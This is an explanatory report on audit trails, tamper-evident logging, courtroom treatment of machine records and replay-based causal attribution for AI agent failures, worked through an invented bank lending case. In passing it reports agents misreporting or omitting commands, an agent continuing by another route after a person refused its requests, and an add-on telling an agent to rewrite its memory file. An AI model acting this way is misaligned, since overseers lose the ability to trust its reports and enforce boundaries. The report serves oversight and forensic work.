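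Reviewers may also lack the information to judge what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

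### Fields that show whether a reviewer could judge

The bank can record the circumstances of each approval as well as the reviewer's name. The table compares two possible records of an approval, with invented values:

| Field | Weak evidence of review | Stronger evidence of review |
|---|---|---|
| What the screen displayed | "Set limit to 15,000?" | The old and new limits, the score, and the policy passage, with a warning that a newer version exists |
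| Time before the answer | 2 seconds | 95 seconds |
| Alternatives offered | Approve, or cancel the whole application | Approve, refuse, enter a lower figure or ask for more information |
| Reviewer's refusals | 0 of the last 400 requests | 22 of the last 400 requests |
| Earlier requests that day | 60 | 4 |

The screen's contents matter most in the lending case. A supervisor who saw only the proposed figure could not have discovered that the agent had used an outdated page, however long they spent on it. The bank should store exactly what the screen displayed, because a later version of the software may display the same request differently. *Let the Agent Do It?* also suggests displaying whether the user can undo an action. The bank can lower a credit limit again, but the customer may already have spent the money.

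The other fields need careful interpretation. Two seconds is too short to read a policy passage, but a long delay may only mean that the reviewer was on the phone, or knew that the bank measures the delay and waited before clicking. A refusal rate of zero could mean that the reviewer approves everything, or that all 400 proposals were correct. To tell these apart, the bank could occasionally insert a proposal it knows to be wrong, as the vendor did in Anthropic's experiment, and block it from taking effect if the reviewer approves it.

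The log should also record when a person refuses an agent's request and what the agent does next. One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, and the agent then carried on by another route. The practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the boundary they had tried to set.

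## Protecting the records and keeping them complete

Suppose the customer in the lending case falls behind on payments and complains a year after the increase. By then, someone at the bank could have replaced "none" in the approval field with a supervisor's name, and the altered entry would look like any other. The bank therefore needs a way to show that nobody has changed the log since the software wrote it and that nothing is missing from it.

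### Who might alter or lose a record

An agent can damage its own log without anyone intending it. Many agents can write and delete files, and one that needs to free disk space might delete its log along with everything else. Text that the agent reads can also direct it to change a particular file. In their scan of OpenClaw, Nian and colleagues found an add-on that instructed the agent to modify its long-term memory file. An add-on could just as easily target a log in the same folder.

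The bank's staff have more access and stronger motives. Whoever deleted the instruction from version 2.2 might also administer the log server. An intruder who takes over that server will probably want to remove traces of the break-in. The company that runs the scoring agent could legitimately delete its records when its retention period ends. Cryptography can't restore them, so the bank has to obtain copies before then.

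The agent is the easiest of these to rule out. A log written by the agent is only another of its own reports, and agents often misreport their work. The bank should have the gateway write the log instead, and give the agent's account no permission to change it. If the gateway signs the entries, the agent must not have access to the signing key either, because it could use the key to sign false entries.

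### Four strengths of protection

Nian and colleagues rank the protection of a log on four levels:

| Level | How it works | Who could still change an old entry unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none | The log is an ordinary file or database table | Anyone who can write to it |
| 1: append-only | The storage system accepts new entries but does not let users delete or reorder old ones | Whoever administers the storage system |
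| 2: hash-chained | Each entry contains a hash of the entry before it | Anyone who can replace the whole log, if nobody else has a copy of its latest hash |
| 3: signed | The recorder also signs entries with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature | Whoever holds the private key, again if nobody else has a copy |

Of the earlier approaches that they compared, only two had any protection that would reveal tampering.

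The bank has to set up this protection before the run, because signing a log proves only that nobody has changed it since the signing. If the bank signed its logs on the day of the complaint, someone could have added the supervisor's name the day before.

### A three-entry hash chain

In a hash chain, the hash of each entry covers its own text and the hash of the entry before it. If *e<sub>i</sub>* is the text of entry *i* and *H* is the hash function, then *h<sub>i</sub>* = *H*(*h*<sub>*i*−1</sub> ∥ *e<sub>i</sub>*). For the lending case, the gateway might write these three entries, with invented times and with hashes cut to four characters:

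| Entry | Text | Hash of the entry before | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:42:07, policy search returned lending policy, version 6 | None | 2f61 |
| 2 | 10:42:15, scoring agent returned 710 | 2f61 | c08d |
| 3 | 10:42:31, limit changed from 5,000 to 15,000, approval "none" | c08d | 71b4 |

Suppose someone changes "version 6" to "version 7" in entry 1, to make it look as if the agent had read the current policy. The hash of entry 1 becomes 9a3e, but entry 2 still contains 2f61, so a program that recomputes the hashes finds the mismatch. Deleting entry 2, swapping two entries or inserting a new entry between existing ones would also cause a mismatch.

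Entry 3 has less protection because nothing follows it. Someone could replace "none" with a supervisor's name and recompute one hash, and the chain would still be consistent. Deleting entry 3 would leave a valid chain of two entries. Entry 3, the change of limit, is the most important entry in this log, but the chain alone does not protect it until the gateway writes another entry.

A more patient forger could change entry 1 and recompute all three hashes. This takes no secret knowledge, since hash functions are public. The only sign of the forgery would be a final hash other than 71b4, and detecting it requires a copy of the original hash that the forger can't change.

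Signatures stop a forger who doesn't have the private key from altering or adding entries, but they don't stop an employee who has it. An intruder can also delete entries from the end, because the remaining signatures are still valid.

A chain also can't show that every action has an entry or that the entries are true. If the agent reached the customer database without going through the gateway, the log would have no entry for that call and would still pass every check. If the gateway recorded the wrong supervisor's name, the chain would preserve the mistake.

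### Outside witnesses and timestamps

To guard against a rewritten chain, the bank can send its latest hash to a witness it doesn't control, such as an auditor, a regulator or a timestamp authority (a service that signs a hash together with the time it received it). The witness learns nothing about the customer from the hash 71b4. If the bank sends its latest hash at 11:00, anyone who later rewrites the entries from 10:42 will produce a chain that conflicts with the witness's copy. This check can't detect rewrites made before 11:00, so the bank should send hashes often.

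Requesting a timestamp for every entry would be slow. According to *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), which proposes a logging format, hashing and signing an entry takes about 2 milliseconds, while a request to a timestamp authority takes 50 to 200. Sharif recommends sending timestamp requests in batches.

To confirm that entry 1 belongs to a simple chain ending in 71b4, the witness needs every later entry, and in a real log most of those would concern other customers. A Merkle tree removes the need for those entries. The software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, the root, remains. To prove that an entry belongs to the log, the bank supplies that entry and one neighbouring hash from each level of the tree. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) reports a test in which a proof for a log of 10,000 entries took 14 hashes, or 448 bytes.

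A Merkle tree also allows a short proof that today's log still begins with yesterday's entries. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, relies on both kinds of proof. These proofs don't prevent the bank from keeping two logs, one to show the regulator and another to show the customer. As Zhang points out, at least two independent verifiers have to compare roots to discover this.

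Witnesses can't reveal an action that nobody recorded, so the bank also needs a count from another system to compare with the log. If the customer database processed 1,000 limit changes in a day and the gateway's log contains 998, either the log is missing two entries or two changes bypassed the gateway.

### Recording before the action

A recorder that writes only after each action will miss an action if it crashes between the action and the write. One that writes only beforehand can show that the gateway authorised the change of limit, but not that the change took place. For high-risk systems, Sharif therefore requires an entry with the authorisation decision before any action that changes something outside the agent, and expects another with the result afterwards. If the later entry is missing, an investigator still knows which action to look up in the customer database.

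Nian and colleagues report measurements from Aegis, a recorder that some of them built. Aegis intercepts each tool call before it runs and checks it against a set of rules. It allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and writes a signed, hash-chained entry. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so the clerk would not notice the delay.

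Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set, but it also raised false alarms on six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). At that rate, a bank with 3,000 tool calls a day would get 36 false alarms. They come from checking calls against rules, so a bank that used the recorder only to keep a log would avoid them, but it would lose the chance to stop a limit of 15,000 before it took effect.

The entries also record only part of the authority chain behind the call. They identify the agent that made the call and the agent's session, but the bank would still need the delegation records for the rest of the chain.

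A recorder can also fail while the agent keeps working. The bank could let the agent continue without a log or stop it until the recorder is running again. Stopping is safer for changes to a customer's account, but a recorder fault would then halt the bank's lending.

### Recovering authorship when the logs are missing

Some of the same researchers developed a method for cases where only an agent system's final text survives. As each agent writes, software slightly shifts its word choices according to a secret key. An auditor with the keys can later estimate which agent wrote each passage, much as one would check for a watermark.

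In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned between 81.8% and 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. In a harder test with all agent identifiers removed, its accuracy fell to between 21.5% and 24.5%, while competing methods reached at most 4.2%. Random guessing among four to six agents would be right about 17% to 25% of the time, so the result of the harder test may be little better than chance, unless that test used a stricter measure than the share of correct guesses.

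At best, the method shows only who wrote a message. In the lending case, it might show that the lending agent wrote the closing message, but not which page the agent had read or whether anyone had approved the limit. Someone also has to build the method into the agents beforehand. A bank that uses a hosted model would probably need the provider to do this, since the provider controls how the model chooses its words.

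Nian and colleagues took all these figures from their own tools, and they acknowledge that independent replication would strengthen the evidence.

### The Agent Audit Trail and Right to History

The Agent Audit Trail specifies the fields of each log entry and how to link the entries. Sharif, who works at the security company CyberSecAI, published version 01 on 19 August 2026 as an individual submission to the IETF. The IETF has not adopted the draft, which will expire on 19 February 2027 unless he renews it.

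Zhang, an independent researcher, argues that people have a right to a complete and verifiable record of what AI agents do on their own computers. *Right to History* presents a prototype called PunkGo, which checks each action an agent submits against its permissions and adds it to a Merkle tree. The two designs differ in what they record:

| | Agent Audit Trail | *Right to History* |
|---|---|---|
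| Configuration | Requires the agent's software version. The model's name is optional, and a hash of the configuration is only a recommendation | No dedicated field |
| Retrieved content | Requires a hash of each tool's response. Has no field for a document's identifier or version | Can name what the agent read. Has no field for its source or version |
| Human involvement | Has fields for referring an action to a person and for a person's override | Records each request for approval and the person's answer |
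| Refused actions | Can record the refusal and the reason | Leaves no entry for an action outside the agent's permissions |
| Protection | Hash chain for each session, with optional signatures and timestamps | Merkle tree, with no outside witness yet |

Neither design would reliably explain the lending case. Of the configuration fields in Sharif's format, only the recommended hash would have changed between versions 2.2 and 2.3. The hash of the search result would help only if the bank had also stored the outdated page.

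The Agent Audit Trail also starts a new chain for each session, with no link to the one before, so someone could delete the whole lending session without breaking any other chain. Sharif recommends storing each session's closing hash in a separate append-only system. Without this step, the bank couldn't rely on the format to reveal a missing session.

The draft is unreliable on the law. It says the AI Act's logging duty starts in August 2026, although the EU had already postponed it, and it presents the log contents required for remote biometric identification as a general requirement. It also describes ISO/IEC 24970, the draft standard on logging, as a standard on system life cycles.

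To test PunkGo, Zhang changed a stored entry directly in the database, and the altered entry failed verification. In another test, an agent submitted 20 actions, five of them outside its permissions. PunkGo recorded the 15 permitted actions and rejected the other five without recording them. Zhang chose this deliberately but suggests logging rejections as an option. The bank would want rejections logged because repeated attempts to exceed a limit are useful evidence.

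Zhang's guarantee of completeness covers only permitted actions that agents submit to PunkGo and have enough budget to perform. Agents run commands outside PunkGo and then report the results, so an agent could omit a command or report a false result. Anyone with full control of the computer could also stop PunkGo and rebuild the log from the beginning.

PunkGo handles about 400 actions a second, which is plenty for one person's agents. Generating a proof took 19 milliseconds with 10,000 entries in the log, but Zhang abandoned a test with 100,000 because filling the log took too long. A bank that wrote ten entries for each of 1,000 applications a day would reach 100,000 entries in ten days.

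### Why monitoring data needs a separate path

Engineers collect monitoring data to see whether a system is fast and free of errors. A sample of runs is often enough for this, and they may delete the data after a few days or weeks. If the bank's monitoring system kept a random 5% of runs, it would have a 95% chance of having no data on the lending case. Also keeping every failed or unusually slow run would not help, because no part of the lending run failed.

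The bank should therefore send its accountability records to a separate store, without sampling and with their own retention period. Sharif proposes two stores. Engineers search and analyse one, while the other is append-only and preferably controlled by someone else, such as a compliance team or an outside auditor. Software compares the two every hour or every day, and any difference indicates tampering or lost data. Sharif estimates that 10,000 entries a day would take up 3.6 to 7.2 GB over a year, before compression and without the full texts.

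### Redaction and access

Deleting a customer's data from a chained entry changes the entry's hash and breaks the chain. To avoid this, the bank can store the text and the secret random value that prevents guessing outside the chain, and put only a hash of the two in the chain. It can then delete the text and the random value without breaking the chain. Sharif requires this separation and forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log.

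The bank could also encrypt each customer's data with a separate key and compute the hashes from the encrypted text. Destroying a customer's key would then make that customer's data unreadable without changing any hashes. Zhang describes this method but has not built it.

If an entry itself must be deleted, Sharif replaces it with a "tombstone" that contains the time and reason for the deletion and the original entry's hash. The next entry still matches that hash, so verification software can accept the gap. But staff could also delete an embarrassing entry and give a plausible reason, such as a customer's request for erasure. The bank should record each deletion in a new entry that names whoever approved it, and send the resulting hash to its outside witness.

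Access should depend on what each person needs. An engineer looking for the missing instruction needs the configuration but not the customer's income. A customer can receive the entries about their own application, with Merkle proofs that those entries are in the log, without seeing anyone else's. The bank should also log who reads the records, which contain financial data and staff names.

### How courts test machine-made records

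A court may ask whether a log is genuine and whether its contents are reliable, and hashes mainly help with the first question. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) explains how the US federal rules separate the two. To authenticate a record, a party needs only enough evidence to support a finding that it is what the party claims. Rule 901(b)(9) allows a party to do this by showing that a process or system produces an accurate result, and Rule 902(13) accepts a certification. The other side can still object that the information is unreliable. A valid hash chain might convince a court that the scoring agent returned 710 without convincing it that the score was right.

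Rule 702 sets the test of reliability for expert witnesses, including those who rely on AI. It doesn't clearly apply when a party offers an AI system's output without an expert, because the other side then has no witness to question about it. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same standards to such output if a court would treat it as expert testimony had it come from a person. The revised draft would normally require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. Under the accompanying note, courts would be expected to review what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output.

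The proposed rule probably wouldn't apply to the bank's log entry for the limit change if the bank used the entry only to show what the agent did. An AI system's analysis concluding that the outdated page caused the increase would be closer to expert testimony, so the rule would probably apply.

Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. On 7 May 2026, Furman's advisory committee decided not to recommend it for the time being. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that month that any version was more than three years from taking effect. In June, the committee above Furman's sent the proposal back for revision and further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The advisory committee scheduled a symposium for October on whether the rule was necessary, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration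 by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as moving slowly towards shelving the project.

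## Replaying the run and measuring what changed the outcome

Even a well-protected log shows only the order of events in a run, not their causes. In the lending case, the old policy page came before the new limit, but so did the score, the clerk's request and every instruction in configuration 2.3. An investigator can use this order to rule out anything that happened too late to matter. To find out which earlier events made a difference, an engineer has to replay the run, which means repeating the recorded decision from a restored state, either unchanged or with one thing altered.

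### Reading a log for causes

A person or a model can read the log to find the step that went wrong, which takes less work than replaying the run, but models often miss the step. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 184 failed runs in which annotators had marked the decisive error. Each model mapped how the steps depended on one another, then predicted how the run would have ended if a step had been corrected. On average, the models found the marked step in 45% of the shorter runs, which had about nine steps each, and in 21% of the longer ones, which averaged 52. Newer models may do better, but the method gave these models the correct answer to the task, which an investigator may not have.

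Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that even a careful reader of a finished log can't distinguish a cause from something that merely accompanied the failure. They examined a safety benchmark in which attacks reached agents through either a service's response or local files and settings. Service responses carried the attack in 84.9% of the unsafe runs, but they also carried it in 84.6% of the test cases, so their high share of the unsafe runs doesn't show a weakness in how agents treat services. After adjusting for the kind of attack and the behaviour it aimed at, they could not tell whether service responses were more or less dangerous than local files and settings. Similarly, the bank's agent starts every application with a policy search, so nearly every raised limit follows one.

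### Why an identical context can give a different result

For each token it generates, a model computes a probability for every candidate, and software picks one at random according to those probabilities. At temperature zero, the lowest setting, the software instead always picks the most likely token, so the same context should in principle give the same text every time.

Running a model again on the same input often doesn't reproduce its output. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) reports that an open-weight model produced 80 different texts when asked about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens and eight as New York City. In an agent's run, a split like this could lead to a different tool call.

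The cause is that computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its total. In floating-point arithmetic, for example, (0.1 + 10<sup>20</sup>) − 10<sup>20</sup> gives 0, while 0.1 + (10<sup>20</sup> − 10<sup>20</sup>) gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, and it affects the order in which the chip adds up the numbers for each request. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference in a total can change which one the model outputs, and all the later text depends on that token.

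The researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected their order, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the change raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a program for running models, adopted the method. But identical output is guaranteed only if the hardware and software stay the same. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, changing the number or version of graphics chips can also change a model's text at temperature zero.

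A bank that rents its model from a provider controls none of this. Pakhomov and Nijkamp resent the same requests to a hosted model with the same seed (the number that starts a random generator), and none of the four responses they could compare matched the original. On a server they controlled, all 34 matched. Four comparisons is a very small sample, and the provider may have ignored the seed. Still, the bank can't count on a single replay to reproduce a hosted model's choice. It has to run many replays and compare how often each outcome occurs.

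### Tools that act and data that change

Fifty replays of the lending case with live tools would change the customer's real credit limit fifty times. Mahale wants every tool labelled by what happens when a call is repeated. A pure tool, such as the policy search, changes nothing, and an idempotent tool changes nothing further after the first call. Other tools have effects that staff can reverse, or effects that are unsafe to repeat. A replay must block any call to an unsafe tool and record that it did so. The bank could send the replayed limit changes to a copy of the customer database.

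A live search may now return the current policy page, so the replay needs the stored result. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes software that stores every model response and tool result under a hash of the request and returns it when the same request recurs. This replay always matches the record because it reuses the stored responses instead of calling the model again. It would give 15,000 every time, which would confirm that the bank had kept enough to replay the run, but not that the model would choose the same figure again.

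To test a cause, an engineer has to combine recorded steps with live ones, which *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) calls cut-point replay. The engineer chooses which steps to replay from the record, and the rest run live with new code. Chawla and Koul tested this method on six recorded failures, using simulated model calls. In all six, the test failed with the faulty code and passed with a safeguard in place.

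The lending case requires replacing the policy page, which the agent received as a tool result. Not all existing tools support this. *NovaFabric* (2026), a recorder for agents, has an experimental mode for altered runs that passes a replaced model response to the rerun agent, but not a replaced tool result, so the bank could not use that mode to swap the page.

An altered page may also lead the agent to make a call that the original run never made, such as a search for exceptions to the cap, so the record would have no result for it. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) recommends an explicit rule for such calls. The bank could answer them from an archived copy of index 118, which the agent had searched in the original run.

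### Checking a replay against the original run

Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that a restored state can pass an identity check and still be wrong. They used 24 states saved partway through tasks in a test environment where tools failed at random, 5% of the time in one condition and 20% in the other. A fixed script made the tool calls instead of a model, so a model's choices could not cause any differences. They restored five copies of each state, confirmed by hash that the copies were identical, and set each copy's random generator to the original run's seed.

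The five copies behaved identically in all 24 states, but they diverged from the original run in 9 states at the lower failure rate and in 20 at the higher one. A random generator produces a fixed sequence of numbers from its seed. The original run had already used part of that sequence when it reached the saved state, while every copy started again from the beginning, so all five diverged in the same way. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp also restored the generator's position, every divergence disappeared.

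A check of final results would have missed the problem because the script retried failed calls until they worked, so the final grade never changed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want anyone who explains a failure by replay to publish a replay certificate, which is a measured rate of agreement between unaltered replays and the original run. They found no such certificate in the earlier replay methods they reviewed. Their own test didn't use a model, so it doesn't show how much such errors would change an agent's decisions.

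The share of replays that match the original run depends on what the engineer compares. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, reran the recorded code of 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. With the settings they had reconstructed, 42 runs matched the original in printed output, database changes and test results. When they also reset the random number generator before each step, 68 matched. Most of the mismatches that the resets removed were in the printed text, such as the expiry times of login tokens. When only database changes and test results were compared, 66 runs matched without the resets and 70 with them.

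Two reconstructions can also match when compared but differ in a way that only shows up later. In one of Liu and Lu's cases, two reconstructions had the same output, test results and stored data. When both then made the same request for a password-reset code, they got the same response but stored different data, because their random number generators were at different positions.

Khatchadourian shows why comparing only the final decisions may not be enough. Claude Sonnet 4 handled 50 invented data problems three times each. It reached the same decision all three times on 84% of them, but used the same tools in the same order on only 26%. It decided to quarantine a record with a negative trade price in all three runs, but called the tool for alerting a person in only one. Two replays at the bank could likewise end with the same limit of 15,000 even though only one included a supervisor's approval.

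An agent will also look more consistent when it is tested fewer times. If it gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, three runs will all agree 73% of the time, but eight runs will all agree only 43% of the time.

### Four sets of 50 runs

Suppose the bank can still use the same model and has stored everything the agent read. An engineer wants to know whether the old page or the missing instruction led to the increase, and defines the outcome as a limit of 15,000 set without human approval. Each replay starts from the clerk's request, with the stored score and a copy of the customer database. If the agent asks a human, the replay ends and counts as a run without the outcome. The engineer runs each combination of page and configuration 50 times, with these invented results:

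| | Old page | Current page |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration 2.3, without the instruction | 46 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| Configuration 2.2, with the instruction | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

The unaltered replay, which uses the old page and configuration 2.3, produced the outcome in 46 of 50 runs. The original result therefore looks typical, and the true rate is probably between 81% and 97%. This replay also serves as a check, because a count as low as 3 of 50 would have meant that either the original result was rare or the engineer had restored the state wrongly.

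Replacing the old page reduces the rate from 0.92 to 0.04, an effect of 0.88. Restoring the instruction reduces it from 0.92 to 0, an effect of 0.92. Each change alone appears to explain nearly all of the rate. But the two effects add up to 1.80, although the rate fell by only 0.92 in total. A report would therefore be wrong to call the page "96% responsible" (0.88/0.92) and the instruction "100% responsible", even though both calculations are correct.

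The effects overlap because the outcome needed both conditions. If the engineer starts instead from the current page and version 2.2, introducing the old page alone adds nothing and removing the instruction alone adds 0.04, so neither change seems to matter. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes this problem for any failure that needs two errors at once. Each error looks fully responsible when the other is present and irrelevant when it is absent.

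### Dividing a joint effect

Shah's solution is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result. It introduces the changes one at a time in every possible order, measures what each adds, and takes the average:

| Order | Added by the old page | Added by removing the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Page, then instruction | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0.92 − 0 = 0.92 |
| Instruction, then page | 0.92 − 0.04 = 0.88 | 0.04 − 0 = 0.04 |
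| **Average** | **0.44** | **0.48** |

The two shares now add up to 0.92. On a simulated failure that needed two errors to occur, Shah's software gave the two errors shares of 0.44 and 0.45. The sum was 0.909, and the correct total was 0.91.

The gap between 0.44 and 0.48 comes entirely from the two runs in which the agent granted 15,000 despite reading the current page. Another 50 runs might well have included no such runs, so the bank should not conclude that the instruction mattered more than the page.

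The split also depends on which conditions the engineer includes. The customer database could have refused any limit above the cap, but nobody had built that check. If the engineer treats the missing check as a third condition and assumes it would have stopped every such change, the page's share falls by a third to 0.29, even though the page is the same. The instruction and the missing check each get 0.31.

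The split also depends on which outcome the bank asks about. Suppose it asks about any limit of 15,000, approved or not, and supervisors would have approved half of the requests under version 2.2. The bottom row of results would then be 23 of 50 and 1 of 50, and the shares would be 0.66 for the page and 0.24 for the instruction. The missing instruction matters less when supervisors approve requests too readily.

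The bank therefore can't use the Shapley value to decide whom to hold responsible, or even what to repair. Correcting either the page or the instruction would have prevented nearly all of these outcomes, so the bank might sensibly start with whichever is easier to keep correct. A share of 0.44 also doesn't show whether anyone had a duty to remove the old page.

### The effect of a single step

The engineer knew which two things to change because the configuration and retrieval records had already pointed to them. When a run has a hundred steps and no obvious cause, an engineer may want to test each step in turn. Shah keeps everything before a step unchanged, has the same model choose that step's action again, and lets the agent continue from there many times. The same software can also force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the earlier text or switch to another model.

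Choosing one action again means that every later action is also chosen again, and those later choices can change the outcome by themselves. Mahale examines the problem in an artificial chain of four steps, each of which produces a 0 or a 1:

- Step 0 is a coin flip that affects nothing.
- Step 1 stands for a retrieval. Its value, *a*<sub>1</sub>, is also a coin flip.
- Step 2 is another coin flip that affects nothing.
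- Step 3 stands for the action. Its value, *a*<sub>3</sub>, is a copy of *a*<sub>1</sub> with probability 0.9 and the opposite of *a*<sub>1</sub> otherwise.

The outcome is *y* = ½*a*<sub>1</sub> + ½*a*<sub>3</sub>. In the recorded run the steps produced 0, 1, 1 and 1, so *y* = 1. Mahale compares three measures, each of which subtracts the recorded outcome from the average outcome after a step is redrawn:

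- The **total effect under fresh randomness** lets the later steps make new random draws. This is what Shah measures.
- The **total effect under fixed randomness** lets the later steps respond to the change but reuses their original random draws.
- The **direct effect** holds the later steps to their original actions.

| Step | Total effect, fresh randomness | Total effect, fixed randomness | Direct effect |
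|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no influence | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| 2, no influence | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, action | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

When a replay uses fresh randomness for the later steps, step 0 gets the same score as the retrieval, even though step 0 has no effect on the outcome. Redrawing step 0 also redraws the retrieval, which lowers the average outcome from 1 to ½. Mahale proves that the two scores are equal on every run of this chain, so more replays would not separate them.

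Fixing the randomness removes the false effects. When the engineer redraws step 0, the retrieval reuses its original draw and is still 1, so the outcome doesn't change. When the engineer redraws the retrieval, step 3 copies the new value, and the outcome is 1 half the time and 0 half the time, a total effect of −0.5. To measure the direct effect, the engineer holds step 3 at 1 while redrawing the retrieval. The average outcome is then ¾, so the direct effect is −0.25. The remaining −0.25 passes through step 3.

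The four sets of lending runs avoid the problem differently, by comparing replays with other replays, all of which make fresh random draws in the later steps. Applied to Mahale's chain, this comparison gives an average outcome of 0.95 when the retrieval is forced to 1 and 0.05 when it is forced to 0, but 0.5 when step 0 is forced to either value. These averages can't show what a change would have done in one particular run, with that run's random draws, which may be what a customer who disputes a decision wants to know.

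### Why a zero does not prove a step harmless

In about one run in ten, step 3 does the opposite of the retrieval. The outcome is then ½*a*<sub>1</sub> + ½(1 − *a*<sub>1</sub>), which equals ½ regardless of what the retrieval produced. The retrieval's total effect under fixed randomness is therefore exactly zero, the same as for the two useless steps. But it still has a direct effect of magnitude 0.25, which is canceled by an equal and opposite effect through step 3.

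The cancellation is exact only because Mahale gave both paths equal weight, as the worst case for this measure. Paths with unequal weights can still partly cancel. For example, a retrieved document might support a loan and also prompt a later check to raise a flag. In a variant of the chain with opposing paths, the total effect is +0.30, the direct effect −0.10 and the effect through later steps +0.40. The later steps' share of the total would be 133%, so Mahale treats a share as undefined whenever the two paths oppose each other.

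A zero can also mean that the test changed nothing. If a model always takes the same action in a given context, redrawing that action leaves the run as it was, however important the step may be. An engineer therefore needs to know how often the redrawn action differed from the original, because if it never did, the zero doesn't show whether the step mattered.

The direct effect is also a weak guide to how the agent normally behaves, because it is estimated from a run in which the retrieval changes and step 3 doesn't. The agent would do that only one time in ten.

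Fixing the randomness is also much harder with a real language model than with four coin flips. Software can reuse the random number behind each token, but once the context differs, the probabilities differ, and the same number may select a different token. In simulations that did not involve a language model, Mahale compared pairs of probability distributions that differed by 18%. Reusing the random number selected the same token up to 63% of the time with a vocabulary of 32 tokens, but as little as 0.4% of the time with 100,000. A method called maximal coupling matched 82% of the time at any vocabulary size, but it requires the probabilities from the original run, which few logs would contain.

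### Three ways to name the responsible step

Shah's rule names the latest step whose effect is clearly different from zero, which is the last point at which choosing again could still have rescued the run. Shah doesn't choose the step with the largest effect because an early, irrelevant step can also show an effect. Mahale applied the rule to 60 simulated runs of the four-step chain, and it named step 3 every time. In 52 of those runs, the retrieval had the largest total effect under fixed randomness, so the two methods disagreed.

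Mahale doesn't count this as an error in Shah's rule, because that rule finds where the outcome became inevitable, while the other method finds the step whose own action changed the outcome. In the lending case, Shah's rule might identify the model's choice of 15,000, while the other method might identify the search that returned the old page. A bank that reports "the step that caused the increase" has to say which kind of step it means.

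*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) uses a yes-or-no score instead. A model proposes three corrected versions of a step, and the step counts as responsible if any of them turns the failure into a success. The method repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%), but it reran the corrected version only for programming tasks and had a model predict the result for the others. A manual audit found that 91% and 86% of the repairs on two web-research benchmarks were correct.

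The score is useful for finding a repair, but less so for explaining a joint failure. In the lending case, correcting either the search or the choice of limit would probably help, so both would score 1. If two errors could each have caused a failure alone, correcting one would leave the other in place, so both would score 0. The model that wrote the corrections also had the right answer for reference. Without it, the repair rate on one benchmark fell by 21 percentage points.

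### What a record needs for this kind of test

Mahale works back from these measures to a specification with four levels:

- **L0** is the documentation and logging that the AI Act will require, in whatever detail the provider chooses.
- **L1** lets an investigator recover the steps of a run in order (requirements R1 to R4).
- **L2** lets an engineer rerun a step with a changed action and the original randomness (R5 to R9).
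- **L3** lets an attribution withstand a challenge from someone who disputes it (R10 to R12).

The table groups the twelve requirements by what Mahale expects them to cost.

| Cost | Requirement | Why the bank would need it |
|---|---|---|
| Labels and format only | R1: an identifier for the run, the number of each step, and the step whose output it used | To know what to hold fixed before the altered step |
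| | R2: the type of each step, such as a model call or a retrieval | To choose a valid way of altering it |
| | R4: a fixed rule for the outcome, with no model call in it | To stop a model's changing judgment from looking like an effect |
| | R7: the model version, serving software and hardware, and whether batch size affects the results | To separate the agent's variation from the server's |
| | R8: what a repeated call to each tool would do | To avoid changing the customer's real limit |
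| | R12: whether each effect was positive or negative, and how often a share was undefined | To reveal effects that oppose each other |
| Storage that grows with use | R3: the input and output of every step, or their hashes with the text still retrievable | To have the old page to put back or replace |
| | R9: the outside data each tool read, and when | To avoid comparing the agent's behaviour in two different worlds |
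| Free at the design stage, impossible later | R5: random draws that depend only on the run, the step and the number of the repeat | To reuse the original randomness |
| Expensive | R6: the probabilities from which the model's tokens came | To use maximal coupling |
| A change of policy | R10: logs kept for as long as the technical documentation | To investigate a complaint that arrives years later |
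| | R11: one organisation that answers for the whole record, or a shared identifier and a list of who holds each part | To include the scoring agent's part of the run |

Mahale believes that most monitoring software already reaches L1. That seems optimistic, because L1 includes the full input and output of every step, and both Microsoft's Copilot log and OpenClaw's ordinary files lacked some of that text. Mahale expects R6 to be the requirement companies are most likely to negotiate away. Without it, the estimates would still be possible but less precise.

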